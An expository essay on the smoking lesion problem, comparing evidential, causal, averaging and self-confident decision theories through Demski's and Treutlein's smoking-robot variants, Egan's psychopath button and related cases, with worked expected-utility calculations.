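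Defenders of EDT reply that this is selection bias. People who burn easily wear sunscreen because they know that they burn. The woman doesn't know whether she does, so her decision can't reflect her skin in the way theirs does. Her reference class should be people who are as ignorant as she is and decide as she does, rather than everyone who wears sunscreen. The defenders add that EDT uses the agent's probabilities about her own situation, given everything she knows, rather than raw population frequencies, and a good model of that situation may show that a statistic doesn't apply. A reply in the comments under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives the example of a dog wagging its tail. The wagging is a sign that the dog is happy, but an EDT agent would ask what follows if it wagged the tail itself, and there is no reason to expect that to go with happiness.

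The critics accept the conclusion about sunscreen but doubt that it follows from EDT. An agent that compares itself only with others who reason exactly as it does will often have no data. If it uses broader data, it has to decide which correlations still apply, and EDT has no rule for this. Even if everyone on record as having fallen from a cliff was drunk and none of them followed EDT, a sober EDT agent would have no reason to expect to survive the fall. The correlation between falling and death holds for that agent because falling causes death, while the correlation between sunscreen and sensitive skin does not hold because sunscreen doesn't cause sensitive skin.

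The critics' medical example is harder for EDT's defenders. Doctors may give a strong HIV treatment mostly to the sickest patients, so treated patients die more often than untreated ones even though the treatment helps. If nobody recorded how sick the patients were, a doctor cannot narrow the reference class to equally sick patients. Statisticians have methods for some such problems, but these rely on causal assumptions, and different causal accounts can fit the same frequencies. Defenders answer that a doctor can use causal knowledge to form her probabilities and then apply EDT to them. Critics think this concedes the point, because the causal reasoning has already solved the problem before EDT is applied.

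Much of this disagreement is about where in an agent the causal reasoning should happen. That question makes little difference for the robots. In the all-EDT population, every robot follows the same theory, has the same beliefs and faces the same choice, so the narrowest class a robot can identify is the whole population. Smoke-lovers in that class smoke more often, so a robot, unlike the woman with the sunscreen, cannot dismiss the statistics as a record of people who decide differently.

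A participant in the forum thread *tobytrem's shortform* argues that the original lesion problem can test a decision procedure only in illegitimate ways. The tester must either mislead the procedure into believing that the statistics describe it, or damage the procedure by putting the lesion inside it. The first objection fails against the robots, because the statistics do describe them. The second has some force, because Demski's design cuts the robots' beliefs off from their own utility functions. But this is an objection to how the robots are built, and widening or narrowing the reference class would not answer it.

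Another comment under Demski's post shows what a robot would need in order to escape. An agent can attempt a mission that has a 50% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. For 10 units, it can first run a computation that will revise this chance to either 1% or 99%. Running the computation and attempting the mission only if the result is 99% has an expected utility of 34.5, compared with −450 for attempting it without the computation. The commenter argues that an EDT agent would still be tempted to skip the computation. If it normally attempts the mission only after a favourable result, then attempting it is evidence of a 99% chance of success, and on that evidence the attempt is worth 89.

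The reply is that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the computation, so the relevant cases are those in which it tried without computing. An agent that explores will have a few such cases, and will have done badly in them. Knowing whether it ran the computation thus lets the agent separate the misleading cases from the relevant ones. A robot would need to know its type to do the same, but it can't know its type before it acts.

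### What the robots have to know

To form the beliefs that support an equilibrium, a robot needs less information than you might expect from the formulas. It only needs to know what proportion of past smokers the hunter destroyed, and what proportion of past abstainers, since these are the only two probabilities in its calculation. It doesn't need to know the population share, the exploration rate or anybody's type.

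Such a record would take a long time to become reliable. With equal numbers and an exploration rate of 1%, 2,000 robots produce about 25 smokers, of which the hunter destroys about 15. Chance typically shifts this 60% proportion by about 10 percentage points in either direction, yet smoke-lovers' choices depend on whether it is above or below 60%. Estimating it to within about one point would take a record of some 2,400 smokers, and so more than 190,000 robots. If exploration were ten times rarer, it would take ten times as many robots. Learning is much easier above the threshold. With 95% smoke-lovers, half of all robots smoke, and a record of one group of 2,000 is enough to estimate the abstainers' chances to within about a point.

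The record must also come from robots that chose only once or forgot their earlier choices. A robot that remembered many such decisions could use them to work out its own type.

The alternative is to calculate the equilibrium in advance, which takes no data but requires much knowledge about the other robots. Some participants in the forum debate suspected that EDT has no definite answer, because its recommendation depends on what the act would reveal, which depends on the recommendation. But in the robots' case, for each population share, exactly one set of frequencies is self-consistent, as long as robots explore and smoking lowers the utility of non-smoke-lovers.

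But the calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are accurate. If the robots wrongly believed that 1% of the population followed CDT, they would expect the hunter to destroy about 66% of smokers, so no smoke-lover would smoke by choice. Only exploring robots would then smoke, and the hunter would destroy half of them. The record would eventually show that the belief was wrong, but with about 20 smokers in every 2,000 robots, the error could last for several generations.

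## Does causal decision theory fail too?

In Demski's story, a smoke-lover gains 10 units by smoking rather than abstaining, whether or not the hunter is coming. A CDT smoke-lover therefore loses nothing by ignoring what smoking would reveal about it. In a comment under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the decision theory researcher Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs so that this information matters. The robots in his version don't care whether they survive. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, but one that smokes and survives becomes terribly sick and loses 100 units. A smoke-lover therefore wants to smoke only if the hunter is going to destroy it anyway, and a non-smoke-lover never wants to smoke.

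| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

The rest of the story is unchanged, including the equal numbers of each type.

### CDT smoke-lovers refuse to smoke

A CDT smoke-lover puts its probability of destruction at 50% whatever it does, so it calculates

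V(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

Abstaining is worth 0, so it abstains. But the hunter will in fact destroy it, and smoking would have gained it 10 units.

An EDT smoke-lover asks what smoking would tell it. Treutlein points out that a non-smoke-lover would have no reason to smoke, whatever it believed. A robot that smokes can therefore conclude that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter will destroy it:

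V(smoke) = 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

So it smokes, correctly expecting a gain. With 1,000 smoke-lovers and an exploration rate of 1%, 990 of them smoke and gain 9,900 units in total. Under CDT, only the 10 exploring smoke-lovers smoke, and they gain 100. In Demski's version, it was the CDT smoke-lovers who gained 9,900.

Treutlein concludes that if ignorance of one's own utility function yields a counterexample to EDT, it yields one to CDT too. He suspects the problem is an inconsistency in the robots' calculations, which multiply a smoke-lover's utilities by the probability of being a non-smoke-lover. He doesn't think the problem is a mistaken causal model, since CDT robots correctly believe that smoking has no influence on their type.

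CDT's recommendation now depends on the population, unlike in Demski's version. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at 10n − 90(1 − n), or 100n − 90, which is positive only if n is above 0.9. Making smoke-lovers more common doesn't remove the problem, because one can always make the sickness worse. Treutlein notes that some payoffs will lead CDT to refuse unless the agent is certain from the start that it is a smoke-lover. At 99% smoke-lovers, for example, CDT refuses if a smoke-lover who smokes and survives loses more than 990 units.

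### EDT smokes only if other smoke-lovers do

Treutlein's calculation for EDT assumes that smoking proves a robot to be a smoke-lover. Whether it does depends on what the other robots do. In general, an EDT smoke-lover calculates

V(smoke) = 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke) − 90

and smokes if the probability is above 0.9.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 robots of each type and that 1% of them explore. If all the smoke-lovers choose to smoke, 990 of them do so, along with 10 exploring non-smoke-lovers. Then 99% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 9 to a smoke-lover, and they all want to keep smoking. If no smoke-lover chooses to smoke, the only smokers are 10 exploring robots of each type. Smoking is then worth −40 to a smoke-lover, and they all want to keep abstaining.

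Both patterns are stable equilibria. A tipping point lies between them, where 90 smoke-lovers and 10 non-smoke-lovers smoke and smoke-lovers are indifferent between smoking and not smoking. If fewer smoke-lovers smoke, those who still do want to stop, and if more smoke, those who don't want to start. In Demski's version, more smoking by smoke-lovers made smoking worse news, which brought the population back to a single equilibrium. Here it makes smoking better news, so any movement away from the tipping point continues.

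The number of stable equilibria also depends on the share of smoke-lovers. The results below are for an exploration rate of 1%:

| Share of smoke-lovers | CDT value of smoking | CDT smoke-lovers | EDT smoke-lovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −85 | abstain | abstain |
| 50% | −40 | abstain | smoke or abstain |
| 80% | −10 | abstain | smoke or abstain |
| 95% | +5 | smoke | smoke |

When 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, even those that smoke by accident are usually smoke-lovers, so an EDT smoke-lover has no reason to abstain. When only 5% are, a population of 2,000 contains 100 smoke-lovers. If they all chose to smoke, 99 would do so, along with 19 exploring non-smoke-lovers, so only 84% of smokers would be smoke-lovers, which is too low to make smoking worthwhile.

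Treutlein's argument from motives can still get the robots out of the abstaining equilibrium if they know they are choosing and not exploring, because they could then reason that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke. In Demski's version, the same knowledge made every smoke-lover abstain. It would also help if robots smoked by accident only when they miscalculated. In the abstaining equilibrium, a smoke-lover has to misjudge the value of smoking by 40 units to smoke, and a non-smoke-lover by 100. If large errors are much rarer than small ones, nearly all accidental smokers are smoke-lovers, which gives the other smoke-lovers a reason to smoke.

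The charge that CDT ignores evidence holds only when other smoke-lovers are already smoking. When half the robots are smoke-lovers and all of them follow CDT, neither type chooses to smoke, so smoking is no evidence of type. An EDT robot that relied on their record would also refuse to smoke. But when smoke-lovers do smoke, even a CDT robot that saw from the record that the hunter had destroyed 99% of past smokers would still evaluate smoking using a 50% chance that it is a smoke-lover.

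### The enchanted sword

Another commenter defends CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a fairy tale. A kingdom has good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which she values at 10. An evil person who takes it suffers extreme itching for the rest of her life, which everyone values at −100. A good person's calculation has the same numbers as a smoke-lover's: +10 if she is good, −90 if she is evil, and 0 if she leaves the sword alone.

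The commenter thinks that a good person who believes most people are evil should clearly leave the sword, since as far as she can tell, she is probably evil too. If she believes most people are good, she should take it. (With these payoffs, more than 90% have to be good.) A real person might notice a warm feeling when she imagined wielding the sword, and reason that an evil person wouldn't have it. But she would be getting extra information by observing her own evaluation, and in the story, as in Treutlein's, people can learn about their type only from what they finally do. The commenter suggests that this extra information is why we feel a good person should take the sword.

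CDT's caution looks more sensible in the sword case than in the robot case. An agent that declines a gamble for lack of information hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, even if it would have won. In Demski's version, a smoke-lover would smoke if it were certain of being either type, so it didn't need to know which it was. In the sword case, it would smoke if it were certain of being a smoke-lover and abstain if it were certain of the opposite, so the right choice depends on the information it lacks.

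But excluding feelings does not exclude all evidence. Suppose that good people in the kingdom usually take the sword, that evil people usually leave it, and that 1% of each act at random. A newcomer can know that 99% of those who took it were good. If she is good, her EDT calculation gives 9 for taking it. If she is evil, heroic deeds are worth nothing to her, so the calculation gives −1 and she leaves it. Good and evil people therefore tend to choose differently, although none of them knows her type beforehand. A defender of CDT replies that this doesn't help, because the newcomer has no evidence that she is good until she has acted. A defender of EDT answers that the newcomer reliably knows in advance what taking the sword would show about her.

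### The absent-minded football fan

Treutlein's comment helped persuade Demski that CDT mishandles unobserved inputs to a decision, and for a while he had almost given up on the theory. Later in 2017, Demski gave his own example. A football fan always forgets which team is his favourite. He knows that he buys team merchandise on impulse and almost always buys his favourite team's. He loves having the right team's things and would hate having the wrong team's. He is now looking at mugs for several teams.

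Suppose there are five teams, each with its own mug, and the fan thinks each team equally likely to be his favourite. The right mug is worth 10 to him, a wrong one −20, and buying nothing 0. In the past, 95% of his purchases were for the right team. For any one of the mugs, the two theories calculate:

CDT: V(buy) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14

EDT: V(buy) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

The CDT fan goes home without a mug, and the EDT fan buys one. EDT gives all five mugs the same value, which doesn't explain how he picks the right one. Demski assumes that the impulse adds a tiny amount to the calculated value of the favourite team's mug, enough to break a tie. He makes this assumption so that the story isn't ill-posed in the way the smoking lesion was.

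The same impulse would guide a fan who follows CDT if he had to buy a mug. Each of the five mugs would be worth −14 to him, so the impulse would break the tie, and he would almost certainly buy the right one. Yet CDT advises him not to buy a mug if he has the choice.

The argument depends on his past purchases, however. If he had only ever bought mugs at random, one in five would have been right, and EDT would also value a mug at −14. He would then buy nothing and never learn that his impulses were reliable. So the fan, like the robots, can get stuck in an equilibrium where he doesn't act and so gets no evidence that acting would be worthwhile.

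According to Demski, EDT agents mistake evidence for influence, while CDT agents ignore the evidence along with the influence. Under EDT, the smoking robots abstain as though abstaining could make them safe. The CDT fan correctly denies that buying a mug could change which team he supports, but he also ignores what the purchase would tell him about which team that is. Demski credits the AI researcher Tom Everitt with the point that CDT agents don't use all the available information when planning.

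Cosmic rays cause a problem for EDT in Soares and Fallenstein's example, and they can cause one for CDT too. A designer might want an agent to treat a very odd decision as a sign that radiation has damaged its circuits, and to shut itself down. CDT would ignore this sign because the damage would be a cause of the decision rather than an effect, so the agent might keep running. Demski doesn't base his argument on this example because he thinks the proper protection is hardware that repeats its calculations.

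### The psychopath button

Philosophers had objected to CDT on similar grounds a decade earlier. In 2007, Andy Egan published a set of cases in which an act is evidence about its own effects. *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (Neuteboom, 2014) discusses the best known of them. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

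Suppose Paul assigns a value of 10 to a world without psychopaths, −100 to his own death, and 0 to not pressing the button. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 95% chance if he presses it.

CDT: V(press) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

EDT: V(press) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

Egan holds that Paul should not press the button and that CDT wrongly implies that he should. In both Paul's case and Treutlein's, the act's effect depends on the agent's type, and the act is evidence of that type, but CDT gives that evidence no weight. The evidence is good news in Treutlein's case, where smoking would be a sign that smoking is safe, and bad news in Paul's, where pressing would be a sign that pressing is fatal.

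The philosopher James Joyce gives the most developed defence of CDT. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), he argues that Egan misapplies the theory by making agents commit before they have used all their information about what their acts would cause. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), he works through another of Egan's cases, in which you have a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and holding fire 0. A lesion makes people miss but also tends to give them the nerve to shoot. The lesion affects 30% of people, and 70% of them shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

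At first, you put the probability that you have the lesion at 30%, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. If you decide to shoot, this probability rises to 75% and the value of shooting falls to −5, which gives you a reason to hold fire. If you decide to hold fire, the probability falls to 12.5% and the value of shooting rises to 7.5, which gives you a reason to shoot.

Joyce replies that CDT specifies how to evaluate acts at each moment, but does not require you to act on your first evaluation. Noticing that you favour shooting is evidence that you have the nerve, and therefore the lesion, so you should revise your probabilities and evaluate again until further reflection changes nothing. This happens when you put the probability of the lesion at 50%, where both acts are worth 0 and CDT permits either. So on his account, CDT does not require you to shoot, and Egan is wrong that only holding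 fire is rational.

How likely you are to shoot at that point depends on how you revise. You end up with a 60% probability of shooting if you hold fixed what your act would reveal about the lesion, and 40% if you hold fixed how strongly the lesion influences people. Joyce leans towards the second method but admits he has no principled argument against the first.

This defence doesn't help CDT with Treutlein's robots. They cannot observe which option they are leaning towards, so they have nothing to revise. Even if they could, they would keep their first evaluation when the types are equally common. Both types start out preferring to abstain, so a robot that noticed this preference would learn nothing about its type. To reach the other answer, it would have to observe how *strongly* it preferred to abstain, since smoking is worth −40 to one type and −100 to the other.

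Other philosophers have proposed that Paul should end up undecided. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that the more Paul leans towards either option, the better the other looks. He suggests that one natural response is for decision theory to recommend a state of mind, possibly indecision, rather than an act. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, likewise treats decision theory as a theory of rational decision making rather than of rational acts.

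Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace let the agent choose a probability of acting, as though it tossed a weighted coin. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that for many of these cases the proposal depends on a miscalculation. In his example, two brother animals, Tom and Tim, are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet "dog" when Tom is a cat and "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are sure to lose. You can't average the values of the two bets, because the bet you end up with is evidence about Tim. Similarly, the act that results from a mixed decision may be evidence about the agent's situation. If the coin is independent of the agent's type, the averaging is correct, but then randomizing does not help. In Joyce's example, a fair coin would make the initial value 2, and simply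 shooting would still be worth 4. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

Another defense of CDT allows only choices that still look best after the agent has made them, but Neuteboom reports that Egan has a counterexample to the original version of this rule. *Egan and Agents* accepts that both theories face counterexamples and revises EDT instead. It proposes a test for cases in which the ordinary conditional probabilities would mislead an EDT agent. In those cases, the agent calculates as if the probabilities were the same for every act. For Demski's smoke-lovers, equal probabilities would make smoking worth 10 more than abstaining, the same result that CDT gives.

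Ahmed (2010) claims more generally in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. This is a concession, since Ahmed defends EDT. If he is right, anyone who accepts CDT's advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to reject CDT because of Paul's case.

Egan's stories also share a weakness with the original smoking lesion. If everyone followed CDT and acted on the first evaluation, everyone would shoot, so shooting would be no evidence of the lesion. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* notes that *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, finds the story of the king ill-posed for similar reasons. Treutlein's robots, like Demski's, avoid this problem.

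### Comparing each act with its alternative

After reading Treutlein's comment, Demski tried to combine what each theory gets right. His rule is for choices between two acts. The agent first updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would perform an act. It then holds those beliefs fixed and asks how much better that act would be than the other one. Demski calls the difference the act's gain:

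Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(the other act))

Here E(U | a) is the expected utility given the act. The agent chooses the act with the larger gain.

For a smoke-lover in Demski's original version, smoking has a gain of +10 and abstaining a gain of −10, so smoke-lovers smoke. The rule also agrees with Egan that Paul shouldn't press the button. With the numbers above, pressing has a gain of −94.5. If Paul still puts his chance of being a psychopath at about 1% when he doesn't press, not pressing has a gain of about −8.9. He would regret either choice, but he would regret not pressing much less.

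Demski thought the rule would also lead the smoke-lovers to smoke in Treutlein's version, with a gain of +10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Treutlein showed that the second figure was wrong. Abstaining is evidence that a robot is a non-smoke-lover, which would survive, and a smoke-lover's decision module assigns −90 to smoking and surviving. Abstaining therefore looks like a lucky escape:

Gain(abstain) = 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

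Smoking gains at most 10, so abstaining is better whenever P(smoke-lover | abstain) is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, that probability is at most 0.5, so abstaining gains at least 40. Demski accepted the correction and had already suspected that the rule was too ad hoc.

In some populations, the gain rule does worse than both CDT and EDT, the theories it was meant to improve on. When 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, CDT and EDT both lead them to smoke except when exploring. Under the gain rule, smoke-lovers can't all do this, because abstaining would then be strong evidence of being a non-smoke-lover and would have a gain of about 74. With an exploration rate of 1%, smoking and abstaining have equal gains when about 79% of smoke-lovers smoke.

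Treutlein noticed that the rule resembles the benchmark theory Ralph Wedgwood proposed in 2013. Wedgwood compares each act, in each possible state, with a benchmark based on the acts available in that state, and weights the differences by the probabilities of the states given the act. If there are two acts and the benchmark is their average, each act's score is half its gain, so under this version Treutlein's smoke-lovers should also abstain. Treutlein says that benchmark theory behaves like CDT when one act has better effects in every state, and more like EDT otherwise. He suspects, citing a 2012 argument by Ahmed, that such theories can produce intransitive preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C.

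### Counting verdicts

In the March 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards*, Anthony DiGiovanni calls it curve-fitting to judge decision theories by how many cases like these they get right. His examples include Demski's remarks about which theory solves the smoking robots and a remark by Treutlein about a different problem.

DiGiovanni objects to the direction of justification. To judge that an agent should smoke is to claim that there are decisive reasons for smoking. If there are, those reasons justify smoking, and the judgement adds no further support. He compares relying on the judgement to the reasoning of someone who finds it obvious that he should play a casino game, and then assigns high probabilities to winning because that would make playing sensible.

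Judgements about cases might still be evidence of good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle but thinks the evidence is weak. People get quick feedback on reasons that are easy to state but very little on reasons that take years to articulate. He has seen no track record showing that philosophers' intuitions predict reasons of the second kind.

If he is right, we can't conclude much from CDT doing better with Demski's payoffs and EDT doing better with Treutlein's. Demski's diagnosis holds up better than a list of verdicts because it identifies two things a theory might get wrong, and we can ask whether each is really a mistake.

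The two counterexamples also differ in strength. DiGiovanni gives several examples of reasons that need no further support, and one is that you should prefer an act if it would certainly have better consequences. For a smoke-lover in Demski's version, smoking has better consequences whether or not the hunter is coming, so this principle supports CDT's advice directly. In Treutlein's version, smoking is better only if the hunter is coming, so the principle recommends neither act. The argument against CDT there needs a different principle, that an agent may rely in advance on what its act would reveal. The sword story gives some reason to doubt that principle.

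## Which utility function belongs with which beliefs?

EDT makes smoke-lovers lose 10 units of utility that they could have had for certain in Demski's version of the story, and CDT does the same in Treutlein's. Treutlein traces both failures to the way the robots calculate. To calculate the value of smoking, a smoke-lover in Demski's version multiplies 10, a smoke-lover's utility for smoking and surviving, by the probability that it is a non-smoke-lover, since only non-smoke-lovers survive. Treutlein objects that the probability treats the robot's type as unknown, although the utility already depends on its actual type.

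Whether this is a mistake depends on what the utilities measure. If the 10 units measure enjoyment of smoking, the calculation is wrong, because a robot that turned out to be a non-smoke-lover would not enjoy it. But a utility function can also express preferences about situations in which the agent would have different tastes. An opera lover may want to keep going to the opera even if he stops enjoying it, because he thinks it worth hearing. A smoke-lover with that attitude to smoking can consistently assign 10 units to smoking in a situation where it is a non-smoke-lover.

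Anyone who accepts the objection can make the factors match in two ways. The robot can average over both types' utility functions, so that its utilities reflect the same uncertainty as its beliefs. Or it can keep its own utility function and use probabilities conditional on its actual type.

### Averaging over types

Treutlein describes averaging as the ordinary way to calculate when one doesn't know one's utility function:

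E[U | a] = Σₜ P(t | a) · E[Uₜ | t, a]

Here t is a type and Uₜ is that type's utility function. The formula multiplies each function's utilities by the probability of having that function. The robots can use it because they know both types' payoffs.

In Demski's version, the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and nobody else, so the outcomes that never happen drop out of the calculation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, the two acts are worth

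V(smoke) = n × (−90) + (1 − n) × (−1)

V(abstain) = n × (−100) + (1 − n) × 0

All the robots calculate the same way, so a robot's act is no evidence of its type. The probabilities are therefore the same for both acts, and EDT and CDT agree.

Smoking is better by 10n − (1 − n), or 11n − 1, so every robot smokes if more than one in eleven is a smoke-lover and abstains if fewer are. When the types are equally common, smoking is worth −45.5 and abstaining −50. The smoke-lovers then get the 10 units they would have missed under EDT, while the non-smoke-lovers each lose 1 unit that they would have kept under either standard theory.

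Averaging doesn't help the smoke-lovers in Treutlein's version. If n is the fraction of robots that are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth 10n − 100(1 − n), which is positive only when n is above 10/11, or about 91%. That is slightly higher than CDT's threshold of 90%.

If the robots all had to do the same thing, averaging would pick the act with the best average result, which is the best type-blind policy. But robots of different types can act differently, because each decision module contains a utility function that differs between the types, and averaging doesn't use that difference.

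EDT and CDT also agree only as long as every robot averages, because smoking is then no evidence about a robot's own tastes. If some robots follow their own tastes, smokers are again more likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 50% of abstainers are smoke-lovers. An averaging EDT robot then values smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × (−1) = −54.4 and abstaining at −50, so it abstains to avoid the bad news that it is more likely to be a smoke-lover.

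### The need for a common scale

The threshold of 1/11 comes from comparing the 10 units that a smoke-lover gains with the 1 unit that a non-smoke-lover loses. Utility functions don't normally support this comparison. Their numbers represent an agent's preferences among gambles, and multiplying all the numbers by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change those preferences, much as a temperature scale can have smaller degrees or a different zero.

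Suppose we multiply all the non-smoke-lovers' utilities by ten. Smoking now lowers their utility by 10 and destruction lowers it by 1,000, but no non-smoke-lover would choose differently in any situation. But for robots that average the utility functions, smoking is now better only if 10n exceeds 10(1 − n), so the threshold for n rises from 1/11 to 1/2. Multiplying by ten again raises it to 10/11. The standard EDT and CDT robots don't have this problem, because each uses only one utility function.

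Adding a constant to one type's utilities doesn't affect the choice between acts if the acts are no evidence of the agent's type, because it raises the value of both acts equally. But suppose that in a mixed population, 40% of smokers and 50% of abstainers are non-smoke-lovers. Adding 100 to all the non-smoke-lovers' utilities then adds 40 to the value of smoking and 50 to the value of abstaining. An EDT robot may then abstain because abstaining is evidence that it belongs to the type with the larger utilities.

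The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) describes the same difficulty for programs that make decisions for users but have only partial information about their preferences. Such a program can assign probabilities to the possible utility functions and maximize what he calls expected expected utility. He warns that its decisions depend on how one represents each function, and he uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when the method gives sensible results.

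One way to fix the scale is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both types. In Demski's version, robots of both types assign −100 to being destroyed without having smoked and 0 to surviving without having smoked. Using these outcomes assumes that non-smoke-lovers mind destruction exactly as much as smoke-lovers do, and neither type's preferences among gambles can show that. In Treutlein's version, the robots don't care about destruction at all, so the scale would need some other basis.

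Philosophers also use the averaging formula for moral uncertainty, with moral theories in place of types, and have the same trouble comparing the theories' scales. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws on an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who propose to set the scales by statistical features such as the range or variance of each theory's values. With this method, the answer for the robots depends on which outcomes we include. In Demski's full table, a smoke-lover's utilities run from −100 to 10 and a non-smoke-lover's from −101 to 0. If we rescale them to equal ranges, the threshold is 9.8%. If we include only the outcomes that can happen, the ranges before rescaling are 10 and 1, and the threshold is 50%.

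Gustafsson argues more generally, in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, that several approaches that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

A similar case is easy to construct for robots. Suppose there are three equally common types of robot, and the robots receive three offers. Each offer is worth 1 to two of the types and −10 to the third, and each type loses on exactly one offer. If the robots rescale the utilities for each offer separately, so that every type has the same amount at stake, two of the three types favour each offer, and the robots accept them all. Each type then gains 1 twice and loses 10 once, for a total of −8, whereas refusing everything would have left it at 0. This comparison adds up utilities only within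 each type, so accepting all three offers is worse for every type, however utilities are scaled between types.

Aboodi discusses the philosopher Jennifer Carr's claim that one can maximize expected value under moral uncertainty without comparing values between theories. In the robots' case, averaging seems to require such comparisons. Every threshold between 0 and 1 corresponds to some ratio between what smoke-lovers gain by smoking and what non-smoke-lovers lose, so choosing a threshold in effect means choosing a ratio.

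### Taking one's actual type for granted

If the robot keeps its own utility function, it needs no common scale, but the probabilities have to change. Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident decision theory (*Mind*, 2024) specifies how.

Isaacs and Levinstein start from Timothy Williamson's idea of luminosity. A condition is luminous if, whenever it obtains, the agent can know that it does. Williamson argues that no interesting condition is luminous, and Isaacs and Levinstein hold that people's credences (the probabilities they assign), utilities and available acts are not. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Someone who thinks she wants to lose weight more than she wants a snack may be surprised when she eats another cookie.

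An agent's decision situation consists of its credences, utilities and available acts. Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a rational agent will not choose an act if the facts of its actual decision situation guarantee that the act will turn out worse than the alternative. They call this principle Anti-Futility.

They illustrate it with Jane, whose credence that it will rain is 1/2. She accepts a bet that pays her $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. It rains and she loses, but she has done nothing wrong, because someone with the same credences and utilities could have won.

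Suppose Jane is unsure what her credence about rain is. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is exactly 1/2. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if her credence is not 1/2 and loses $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she should accept it according to standard decision theory. But her credence is in fact 1/2, so nobody in her decision situation could win the bet, and accepting it violates Anti-Futility.

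Smoke-lovers make the same kind of mistake when they abstain under EDT in Demski's version and under CDT in Treutlein's. A robot's utility function is part of its decision situation, and here it determines whether the hunter will come. So no agent in a smoke-lover's decision situation could do better by abstaining in either version.

Anti-Futility is stronger than dominance, which rules out an act only if an alternative is better in every possible state. Dominance rules out only the choice of the EDT smoke-lovers in Demski's version, while Anti-Futility also rules out that of the CDT smoke-lovers in Treutlein's, because Anti-Futility does not account for the possibility that the robot is of the other type.

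A defender of CDT can reject Anti-Futility because it implies that a good person should take the enchanted sword even if she thinks most people are evil and has no way of finding out that she is good. The main dispute about self-confident decision theory is whether it is reasonable to require this of her.

### How the rule works

In the formal model, there is a set of possible worlds, and the agent can have different credences, utilities and available acts in each. Let P and U be its credences and utility function in the actual world, and let v range over all the worlds. Standard EDT weights the utilities by P(v | a). Let D be the set of worlds in which the agent has exactly the decision situation it actually has. Self-confident EDT conditions on D as well:

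V(a) = Σᵥ P(v | a, D) · U(a, v)

Self-confident CDT likewise replaces the agent's credences with its credences given D, then calculates the effects of each act as usual. In both cases, only the calculation uses the credences given D. The agent does not learn what its decision situation is, and its beliefs do not change.

The robot is a smoke-lover in some worlds and not in others. Its credences and options are the same in both kinds of world, but its utilities differ. A smoke-lover's calculation therefore leaves out the worlds in which it is a non-smoke-lover. In Demski's version, a smoke-lover gets −90 for smoking and −100 for abstaining, so it smokes. A non-smoke-lover gets −1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. In Treutlein's version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover and −100 to a non-smoke-lover, and abstaining is worth 0 to both, so again only the smoke-lovers smoke.

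EDT and CDT give the same values here because, once the calculation assumes the robot's type, smoking provides no further evidence about the hunter. Smoking frequencies no longer affect the decision, and neither does the share of smoke-lovers. Almost all smokers are now smoke-lovers, so a robot that sees itself smoking will conclude that it is probably one, but this no longer deters it because the calculation already assumes its type.

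The exploration rate doesn't matter either, as long as it is above zero. Self-confident EDT still conditions on the act, and if no smoke-lover ever abstained, the probabilities given "smoke-lover and abstains" would be undefined.

With equal numbers of each type, and leaving exploration aside, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Demski's version: smoke-lovers | Demski's version: others | Treutlein's version: smoke-lovers | Treutlein's version: others |
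|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | nearly all abstain | abstain | smoke or abstain | abstain |
| CDT | smoke | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Averaging | smoke | smoke | abstain | abstain |
| Self-confident EDT or CDT | smoke | abstain | smoke | abstain |

The self-confident rule also answers Treutlein's objection, since the probabilities and the utilities both depend on the robot's actual type. Isaacs and Levinstein mention in a footnote that a theory might maximize a mix of the agent's possible utility functions, and say that this makes no difference to their discussion. It can't make a difference for a self-confident theory, because the agent has the same utility function in every world in D.

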